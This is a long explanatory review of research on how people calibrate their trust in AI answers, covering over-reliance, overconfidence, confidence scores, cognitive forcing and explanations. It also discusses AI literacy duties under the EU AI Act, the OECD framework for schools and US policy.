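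Users can also save time by choosing which answers to check. In this example, checking every answer wastes time if the AI is wrong 5% of the time. But suppose a user can pick out 20 suspicious answers in every 100, and these include four of the five errors. Checking only those 20 takes 40 minutes and saves 120.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) describes lessons that apply this idea to whole tools. Students learn to check every reference that a general-purpose language model generates, but only a quarter of the facts that a tool such as Elicit extracts directly from a paper, where errors are much rarer. This kind of knowledge about AI helps students decide where to look for errors, although it doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

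In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always checked a language model's output, 51% checked selectively, and 11% never checked. One participant was more likely to check when an error would matter more, when they didn't know enough to judge the answer themselves, and when the answer seemed illogical.

People can easily overestimate how many errors a check will find. Yazan and colleagues found no sign that people who opened more ordinary websites were more accurate, perhaps partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict. People who consulted another AI were more accurate, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. The second AI therefore seems to have confirmed right answers more than it exposed wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments in which searching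 online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

In the example, someone who never checks an AI that is wrong 2% of the time is making a sensible choice, although she accepts all its errors. An experiment that showed her only wrong answers would find extreme over-reliance, even though her trust may be well calibrated. Still, if a million people each accept ten answers a day from this AI, they accept about 200,000 wrong ones a day.

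People also check AI output less than they should when they count only their own losses. A student may lose nothing by leaving an invented reference in an essay that nobody checks, but a researcher who publishes one wastes the time of everyone who looks for it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that many readers each have to verify the same work.

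### Misjudging one's own performance

People who know that AI errs may still accept its errors if they underestimate how many of their answers are wrong. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 Americans to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, consulting ChatGPT at least once per problem, and then estimate how many they had solved correctly. On average, participants solved 13.0 but thought they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.5.

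In a second study, the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates and added their own comparison group without AI. They analysed data from 452 people and again found large overestimates.

| Participants | Average score (of 20) | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT (246) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT (245) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
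| Second study, without AI (207) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second study, ChatGPT raised scores by more than three points, but people overestimated their scores by about four points with or without it. The study therefore provides no evidence that AI made people more overconfident. Their confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to whether those answers were right. People using ChatGPT gave an average confidence of 86 out of 100 when they were right and 83 when they were wrong.

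An overestimate this large can change whether checking seems worthwhile. People using ChatGPT in the second study thought about 14% of their answers were wrong, when the true figure was 33%. If an error took 20 minutes to fix, and the other figures were as before, checking would save time when more than 20% of answers were wrong. These people would have skipped checks they should have made, because their estimate was below 20%.

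They probably misjudged ChatGPT as well as themselves. After the first study, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved nearly 18 of the problems, but it averaged under 14. About 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that self-assessment is also hard with AI because a novice's essay can look like an expert's, so the quality of the work no longer shows the writer how much she knows.

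The result that attracted the most attention was that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. Fernandes and colleagues measured literacy with SNAIL, a questionnaire in which people rate themselves on 31 items about technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. Only technical understanding was clearly linked to overestimation in both studies, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20. Technical understanding therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation, and it had no clear link with actual scores.

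In Aalto University's press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The data don't show this, because people who tend to rate themselves highly will probably do so both on a questionnaire about AI and when guessing their test score, whatever they know. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of self-ratings, which also failed to predict how the French pupils handled a chatbot's answers. An objective test of AI literacy might give a different result.

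People do not always overestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Each group underestimated its score by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 questions, with no clear difference between the groups that had used AI and the one that had not.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit they don't know something when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about films and let them decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also see advice from a language model.

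The researchers chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get wrong. They asked about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online texts rarely mention such details, so a model trained largely on those texts would probably invent an answer. Step 3.5 Flash was wrong almost every time.

*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), a report on the news site The Next Web, presents three results together, but they come from different experiments. "I don't know" replies fell from 44% to 3% in experiment 1b, which had 310 people. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9% across the groups without bonuses in experiments 2, 3 and 4. Confidence rose from 30% to 76% in experiment 2 alone. In the groups with bonuses, people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

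| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, no bonus | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, bonus | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no bonus | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, bonus | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no bonus | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
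| 4, bonus | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The fall in "I don't know" replies occurred in every experiment, including experiment 4, where the AI's answer appeared unrequested. Accuracy also fell, from 27.5% to 9.2%, so on average people lost at least 66% of the correct answers they would have given on their own. Some must have given up a right answer they knew or had guessed, rather than using the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge.

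Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was usually wrong. But the participants may have had no reason to suspect that. Three more advanced models that the researchers tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so people used to such models could reasonably expect a right answer about a film. The experiments show that people deferred to a bad adviser, but not that they would have done so if they had known how bad it was. The experiments also included almost no right advice, so they can't show how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

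The "I don't know" figures also include blank replies and random typing. A bored participant who might have left a question blank without AI could copy an answer when AI was available. Part of the fall may therefore have occurred because AI made answering easier.

People seem able to do better when a bonus gives them a reason to. In experiment 3, they asked for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions with a bonus, compared with 5.3 without one, and they got more answers right. But even with a bonus, people with AI said "I don't know" much less often than people without AI.

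One explanation, from *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), is that people normally notice that they don't know something because they struggle with it, and an instant, fluent answer removes that struggle, especially for novices. An answer that looks complete may have a similar effect. One participant in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) said they didn't check because the AI had summarised all the key information, but a summary can seem complete and still be wrong.

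Marcoccia and colleagues can't yet say whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer, or stopped noticing their own uncertainty. They didn't test AI literacy, and they leave open whether teaching people how and when language models fail would make them more willing to say "I don't know".

### Habit

People who have accepted many answers without any bad result may stop thinking about whether to check. An experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests that checking depends more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open one, while which question they were answering made almost no difference. The experiment took only about 20 minutes, so it doesn't show how these differences between people develop.

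In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about longer-term habits. Students rated their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it for coursework, and three habits of thought. Those who trusted it more used it more (a standardised coefficient of 0.64). With each additional standard deviation of use, students reported 0.66 standard deviations less reflection, 0.41 less critical thinking and 0.21 less need to understand the material.

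Experience with AI did not appear to protect students. Choudhuri and colleagues found no clear difference in these relationships between more and less experienced students. Students who liked technology, tolerated risk or felt confident with computers used AI more, and so tended to report reflecting less.

Choudhuri and colleagues suspect a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who hand their thinking to AI get less practice, become less able to work alone and then need AI more. If this happens, students will also take longer to check AI's answers and find fewer of its errors. But the survey collected all its data at one time, so it can't show what causes what. For example, students who dislike puzzling over problems may use AI more. The survey also relied on self-ratings and did not observe whether anyone accepted a wrong answer. To test for a cycle, researchers would have to follow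 students for months or years and measure how much they use AI and how well they find errors.

### Knowing what a chatbot is and treating it otherwise

Some philosophers doubt that more knowledge would help. 4TU.Ethics' *I know very well, but all the same…* (2026), a blog post from a network of four Dutch technical universities, begins with a story about ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a therapist. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him build it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The post argues that AI literacy can't protect people from harmful attachment to chatbots, because the problem is often what they want rather than what they know. *The dialectic of desire* goes further and argues that people's relations with chatbots rest partly on a desire not to know.

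The story is weaker evidence than it looks, because the secretary may only have wanted privacy, as someone writing a diary might, without thinking that ELIZA understood her. People may also treat chatbots like people without any deep desire to do so. Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026) argue in *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human* that the likeness to human conversation misleads users. Bhat and Long similarly blame design features such as simulated typing and an affirming tone, which make chatbots seem to care.

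The argument is about companionship, and it is most convincing there. A lonely person can know that a chatbot feels nothing and still enjoy its company, without being wrong about any fact. Zhou and colleagues' findings from testing the cards fit this view, since people preferred a language model for emotional companionship whether or not they had read about its risks. Someone who asks about a drug dose, by contrast, wants the right answer and has good reason to use any knowledge that would help her find it.

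Feelings can still affect how people treat factual answers. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that used emojis and friendly phrases, and their odds of agreeing with its wrong answers were about twice as high as other participants'. Their agreement with its right answers seemed to rise by a similar amount, although that increase could be due to chance. Friendliness appears to have made people more accepting in general. People may also want an answer to be true because it suits their politics or lets them finish an essay sooner.

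Telling people that a particular answer is wrong is one way to separate these explanations. People who only lacked knowledge should then reject the answer, while people who wanted it to be true might keep believing it. Spearing and colleagues found that a correction placed after a misleading article reduced the article's influence, which suggests that missing knowledge explains at least part of why people accept AI's factual errors.

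## Can the design of AI tools calibrate trust better than teaching?

A lesson about AI comes before the answers that people will have to judge, so it can only describe errors in general. An AI tool can help while a person is deciding whether to trust a particular answer. It can show how likely the answer is to be right, give reasons and evidence, or make the person give their own answer first. Such help could give users a reason to doubt one answer more than another, which most of them lack.

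### What a confidence score can tell a user

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each answer. These scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. This is different from calibrated trust, which is a property of the user.

Calibrated confidence scores may not help users spot errors. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. If it marks every answer as 90% likely to be right, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from them which ten answers are wrong. Now suppose it marks 50 answers as 98% likely to be right and gets 49 of them right, and marks the other 50 answers as 82% likely and gets 41 right. These scores are also perfectly calibrated, but nine of the ten errors are among the answers marked 82%. A user who knew nothing about the subject and accepted only the answers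 marked 98% would have a d′ of about 1.4.

Scores like these also show which answers are worth checking. In the earlier example of an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, a user lost 600 minutes over 100 answers if she checked none of them and 500 if she checked them all. If she checks only the 50 answers marked 82%, she spends 100 minutes checking and loses an average of 330 to the errors she misses, for a total of 430.

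### People follow the score, right or wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people use an AI's confidence labels. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles (high when the AI was right or low when it was wrong), misleading on seven and medium on five.

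The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points with helpful labels, but by only 2 points with misleading ones, an increase that could be due to chance. With misleading labels, people gave up right answers more often when the AI was wrong but highly confident, and most of those who started with a wrong answer failed to correct it when the AI was right but unconfident.

The helpful labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "well-calibrated", were right every time, whereas answers that a calibrated AI marks 80% are wrong one time in five. The 20 points are therefore closer to the most a score could achieve on these puzzles than to what an ordinary calibrated score would achieve.

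The labels were also nearly uninformative overall, since they were right for eight puzzles and wrong for seven. Each participant saw both right and wrong labels. The experiment therefore shows that people follow confidence labels and benefit when the labels happen to be right, but it gives little evidence that people can tell good labels from bad ones. Participants rated the AI's advice as slightly more useful when the labels were helpful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), but each puzzle always came with the same label, so differences between the puzzles could explain such a small gap.

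Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether an AI's confidence scores were accurate. In their first experiment, 126 people identified photos as New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten photos without feedback, only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI noticed that its scores were too low, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that they were too high. Most thought the scores were about right.

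They could hardly have done better, because the difference between 70% and 80% over ten photos is one answer, and nobody told them which answers were right. But the scores still affected what they did. On 30 further photos, the calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5.

An AI's confidence scores may also affect how people judge themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence. An overconfident AI could therefore make its users overconfident too.

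Confidence scores from real language models can be poor guides when people most need them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence score predicted who was right little better than chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result may not hold for today's models.

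### Colour-coded signals for doctors

After the trial in which ChatGPT's errors misled trained doctors in Pakistan, Qazi's team designed a second trial to test whether signals of this kind would help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors with at least ten hours of training in language models assess six fictitious patients, using advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contains errors in three cases. One group receives only the advice, and the other also receives a nudge. According to the trial's registration, as copied on the website Syfrah, the nudge combines an "accuracy anchor", which gives doctors a baseline for how accurate the model is, with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

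A general accuracy figure is the same for all six cases, so it can change how readily doctors accept advice (c) but can't help them decide which advice to accept. The colours can improve discrimination (d′) if they differ between sound and flawed advice. But if the model assigns high confidence to a wrong diagnosis, the colour will make the error more convincing, as the misleading labels did in the puzzle experiment. Because the same doctors receive both the accuracy figure and the colours, the trial can't separate their effects.

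The registration describes this design but contains no results, so it is not evidence that the nudge works. Because every doctor in the trial has had training, the trial can measure only what the signals add to teaching.

### Making people answer first

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this idea, called cognitive forcing, to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make professionals stop and think. In AI tools, it usually requires people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Other versions make them wait, or ask them why the AI might be wrong.

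The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people preferred other designs to the ones that improved their decisions, and the benefits went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. These people probably need the help least, since they are more likely to think about an answer anyway.

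Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people who dislike effortful thinking. Forcing people to stop and think helps only if they can then work out the answer, which is very hard to do when predicting violence.

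Answering before seeing an AI's advice can also make people reluctant to change their answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then an explanation of it. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the prediction, although the researchers had told them that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time. Many would probably have done better by accepting every prediction. Each additional point of confidence in their first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a recommendation that contradicted it.

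The quiz players in the tournaments by Gor and colleagues also answered first, and they handled AI advice much better. They gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion in only 1.7% of cases, and missed a chance to adopt a right one in 3.9%. But each team saw answers from two AIs, and when one repeated the team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

Cognitive forcing therefore suits tasks that people can do well alone and where accepting an AI's error is much worse than missing its correction. A doctor reading a familiar kind of scan may benefit from recording an answer before seeing the AI's, but a tourist translating a menu from a language she can't read has no useful first answer to record.

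### When explanations help

In several experiments, showing people explanations for an AI's answers has mostly made them agree with the AI more, even though explanations might be expected to reduce misplaced trust by helping users notice bad reasoning.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars. An AI that was right 75% of the time combined separate assessments of the photos and the specifications. Some people saw only the combined assessment, while others also saw the two separate ones. Half of each group also received written explanations. The table gives the reported rates and the d′ and c calculated from them.

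| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 69.9% | 60.0% | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Explanations | 74.6% | 62.3% | 0.35 | −0.49 |
| Combined verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| Separate assessments as well | 74.7% | 64.2% | 0.30 | −0.51 |

Both additions made people more likely to accept advice, but neither clearly helped them tell right advice from wrong. Explanations still raised the share of good decisions by about 3 percentage points, because three-quarters of the advice was right and people accepted more of it. Even the group that saw both explanations and separate assessments made good decisions in only 66.9% of cases, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

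The separate assessments had their effect only when they agreed with each other. In those cases, people accepted 80% of the right advice instead of 71%, and 75% of the wrong advice instead of 62.5%. People treated agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its assessments agreed. The same model also produced both assessments, and it could easily make the same mistake twice. A chatbot user who repeats a question and gets the same answer may be making this error.

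In these experiments, the explanations described the AI's reasoning but gave people little new information about the car. An explanation is more useful when it makes the answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises the five experiments behind the earlier proposal about the effort of checking. By its account, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

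*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot whose claims are easy to check. For example, when it states that 67.3% of South African mobile users added an item to their shopping cart, a user can point at the figure to see which visits the system selected and what it counted. With these links, people judged right claims to be more accurate and wrong ones less accurate, a sign that they could better tell the two apart. The study did not measure whether people would have acted on the claims. Gor and colleagues also found that explanations citing specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

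Showing people the evidence may matter more than giving them explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people fact-checked eight claims with an AI that was right about half of them. They could open two documents that the AI had used, then either use its verdict or do more research. They used 73% of its right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0. It made no clear difference whether they saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or neither.

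Explanations did reduce how much evidence people read. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. An explanation can therefore lead people to skip the evidence it summarises, which is risky when the summary is wrong.

Everyone in this experiment had access to the documents, so it can't show how much worse people would have done without them. The documents were also unusually easy to reach. Warren and colleagues cite studies in which people clicked only 10–28% of links to outside sources. If people read evidence when it is one click away on the same page but ignore it when it is on another website, putting it on the same page could do more than a lesson on why to check sources.

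### Who decides what the signal shows

A tool can warn people about a doubtful answer only if its makers know which answers are doubtful. To calibrate a confidence score, they have to compare it with how often the tool is right on many questions whose answers someone has already marked. A score calibrated on exam questions may be wrong for real patients, and a new version of the model needs new tests. Long answers are harder to score because one paragraph may contain both an almost certain claim and a guess.

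Makers also have to be willing to show users what they know about their AI's reliability. People in the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues rated advice as more useful when the AI was highly confident than when it was unconfident (2.48 against 1.87). A company that wants satisfied customers could gain by making its product seem more confident than it is, and most users would not notice. Companies have a similar reason to leave out cognitive forcing, because users dislike it. None of these experiments tested how companies behave, so this is only an inference about their incentives.

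An AI that overstates its confidence can help users. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and others in which people made better decisions when the AI's confidence scores were inflated, apparently because they would otherwise have given the scores too little weight. Li and colleagues warn that a company could inflate scores in the same way to steer people into choices that harm them, and ask whether regulators should require scores to match the AI's accuracy.

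Makers of AI tools can't calibrate a confidence score for a question without a right answer, such as whether someone should leave her job. A score would make such advice look measurable when it isn't. A tool could still help by stating what the advice assumes, such as that she cares more about money than free time.

### Teaching and design compared

The experiments by Li and colleagues come close to comparing teaching with design directly. In a second experiment, another 126 people did the same photo task, but first learned whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and what that term meant. After each of the ten practice photos, they also learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end of the practice, how accurate the AI had been.

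| AI's average score (true accuracy 70%) | Accuracy gain without the lesson | Accuracy gain with the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, underconfident | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70%, calibrated | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80%, overconfident | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

After the lesson, about three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem, but their decisions hardly improved. With the overconfident AI, the lesson reduced misuse but increased disuse. People learned that its confidence scores were too high, but they also lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as before. Calibrated scores added about 5 points with or without the lesson.

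For this task, fixing the scores helped more than teaching people that the scores were wrong. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers ran the experiments one after the other and did not randomly assign people to them. Each group had 42 people, so the lesson could have raised accuracy with the overconfident AI by up to about 4 points without the experiment detecting it. The lesson was also short, whereas people in Li and Steyvers' dot experiment had feedback on 50 judgements and did learn to allow for an AI that overstated its confidence.

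The introduction people read before using an AI tool may affect their trust less than the answers they then see. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) gave 418 British adults one of five introductions to an AI that assesses photos of skin lesions, followed by one of five sets of 15 cases. How well people's trust matched the AI's performance depended much more on which cases they saw than on which introduction they had read. Their calibration did not steadily improve over the 15 cases, even though each assessment came with a reliability score.

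Teaching can still make a signal more useful. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025) compared people who saw only an AI's recommendations with people who also saw how uncertain the AI was. Showing the uncertainty did not improve their joint performance with the AI. When the researchers added guidance on what humans and the AI were each good at, people kept their own right answers more often when the AI was wrong, and overall performance improved somewhat. This improvement suggests that the guidance did more than make people stick to their own answers, although the result doesn't show how well it would have worked without the uncertainty display. Users who are unsure themselves don't know what to do when warned that the AI is unsure too, and the guidance may have helped by telling them when to follow their own judgement.

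## What do laws and school programmes ask of AI literacy?

The European Union has made AI literacy a legal duty for employers, and many schools are adding it to their lessons. AI literacy should help people make informed decisions and get the greatest benefit from AI, while protecting rights, health and safety and enabling democratic control, according to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD*, Roxana Mînzatu, a vice-president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), calls responsible use of AI essential for competitiveness, democracy and social cohesion.

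These lists do not include calibrated trust, but several of their aims depend on it. Workers lose the benefits of AI when they reject correct output, and they can endanger health and safety when they accept incorrect output. A programme that taught only caution would help protect health and safety at the expense of AI's benefits.

### The employer's duty in the EU AI Act

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act covers providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service, and deployers, which use them at work. From 2 February 2025, it required both to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff (quoted in Data Protection Report, *AI literacy*, 2025), but the Act did not define "sufficient".

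The European Commission left most of the details to employers. Its *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers on the original duty, advises them to explain to staff what AI is, which systems the organisation uses and what the risks are. For example, staff who write advertisements with ChatGPT should learn that it can make things up. Employers do not have to measure what their staff know, and an internal record of training is enough.

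In November 2025, the Commission proposed to drop the duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Commission and member states would instead have encouraged organisations to promote AI literacy. The European Parliament wanted to keep an obligation and adopted its amendments to the proposal by 569 votes to 45, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

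The outcome was Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. The amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, now requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". It does not require them to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples, and the board that coordinates national authorities must recommend common objectives.

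The change may make little practical difference, because neither version requires employers to check whether staff have reached a sufficient level. An employer can comply with either by running a suitable course and keeping the attendance list. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends regularly evaluating whether training has met its objectives, but leaves the method to the employer.

Enforcement may also give employers more legal reason to make staff sceptical of AI than to teach them to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The European Commission expected penalties to be more likely after an incident caused by poor training, and the Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. Accepting a wrong output can cause an accident that investigators trace back to the AI, whereas rejecting a right one usually just wastes time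 or money, which nobody investigates.

In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) conclude that no published evidence shows any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. They point out that corporate training mostly aims at productivity, that nobody accredits the courses, and that researchers designed the validated tests of AI literacy for students and the general public. Their conclusion is too strong if literacy means knowledge, because school courses clearly increase knowledge and the amended article requires only measures that support literacy. It is much more plausible if literacy means noticing when an AI system at work goes wrong.

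Velasco and colleagues propose three levels of training: one for everyone, one for people whose jobs require AI, and one for people who oversee high-risk systems. Only the third would require a documented assessment of competence. They want governments to develop a validated measure of understanding before anyone issues certificates, because certificates issued now would only make untested courses look rigorous. But even a good test of understanding would not show whether people accept the right AI outputs.

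### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

The Act is stricter about high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, detect anomalies, interpret output correctly and override it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on output automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary training and authority.

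These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

Awareness of automation bias helps somewhat. After learning about it, Skitka's students followed about a third fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unannounced events as before. ChatGPT's errors also misled the trained doctors in Pakistan, although that trial could not show whether their training had helped.

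An overseer can understand automation bias and still be unable to tell a sound recommendation from a flawed one. The other abilities in Article 14, especially detecting anomalies and interpreting output, are closer to that skill. The article also places its demands on the system's design, which is sensible given that better confidence scores helped people more than a lesson about bad ones. It lacks a test of whether overseers catch errors and accept correct output.

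Lawmakers would struggle to set a pass mark that suited both a hiring tool and a border control system. They could still require deployers to measure performance, for example by giving overseers past cases with known outcomes and planting errors in some of the system's recommendations. Such a test would be imprecise for one person, since an overseer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. It would be more informative about a whole team, and about whether the system's design makes errors visible.

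Article 14 also has a safeguard that does not depend on awareness. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka found that adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, but her pairs worked together. Separate checks may work better if neither person assumes the other will catch the mistake.

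### The OECD and Commission framework for schools

In June 2026, the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a final AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that over 2,000 people from more than 100 countries commented on the draft. The final version puts more weight than the draft on metacognition and on deciding when not to use AI.

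*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) is the OECD and European Union's AI literacy framework for schools. It contains 19 competences in four domains (engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it), according to Digital Watch's *EU and OECD launch AI literacy framework for schools*. One competence comes very close to calibrated trust, because pupils learn to evaluate whether they should accept, revise or reject AI outputs. Beginners learn why and how to verify an output, intermediate pupils check it against trusted sources, and advanced pupils justify their decision.

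The suggested activities give pupils practice in judging particular AI outputs. In one, they plan a tourist's visit to their home town and check an AI's restaurant recommendations for places that are outdated or invented. In another, they compare AI-generated interpretations of a historical event with primary or secondary sources and argue for the one they would put in a report. Both are better practice than the garbled map in Charleston, because pupils might otherwise miss the errors.

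Accepting an output is one of the three options, so a pupil who rejects everything has not mastered the competence. A teacher who uses only faulty examples could still reward that pupil. The framework describes what pupils should be able to do but does not test whether they can do it.

### The PISA test planned for 2029

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds every few years, and its 2029 round will cover some of these skills as part of media and AI literacy. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run PISA 2029, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part.

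Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, set out a first draft of what the test will cover, which the OECD will revise. They divide media and AI literacy into five competences and recommend spending a quarter of test time on analysing and evaluating content and another quarter on creating it. Some tasks will be short questions, and others will put pupils in a simulated computer environment with tools such as a browser, a chat program or an AI system. They include the simulations because answers to abstract questions may not match what pupils would really do. This concern is sound, since questionnaires poorly predicted what French pupils did with a chatbot.

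In the draft's worked example, pupils play journalists whose manager asks them to verify a news story. They search a simulated web, decide whether the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, and submit sources that support their verdict. A pupil who dismissed every story would fail whenever the story was accurate. But the example tests judgement of news, and involves AI only in a possible follow-up task of making a social media post.

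Other proposed tasks come closer to measuring reliance on AI. Pupils might have to tell a text generator's accurate responses from erroneous or manipulative ones. In a task called "To Use AI or Not?", they would say when they would use an AI system such as a chatbot, so the task would record an intention rather than a decision about an actual answer. A questionnaire would cover pupils' attitudes to AI and how much they have learned about it at school.

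Vargas-Madriz and colleagues want pupils to approach digital content with "a healthy dose of skepticism". If most of the AI responses in the final test are wrong, pupils can score well through scepticism alone, and countries that teach distrust of AI will appear to have the most literate pupils.

### Policy in the United States

The US government has relied on encouragement. According to Velasco and colleagues, a 2025 executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, but does not oblige employers to take part. The Department of Labor's AI literacy framework, published on 13 February 2026, is voluntary, according to LexBlog's *New DOL Guidance Encourages Employer AI Literacy Training* (2026). Girdley's *U.S. Department of Labor Issues Framework for AI Literacy* lists evaluating AI outputs as one of the framework's five content areas, along with understanding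 AI, exploring its uses, directing it and using it responsibly.

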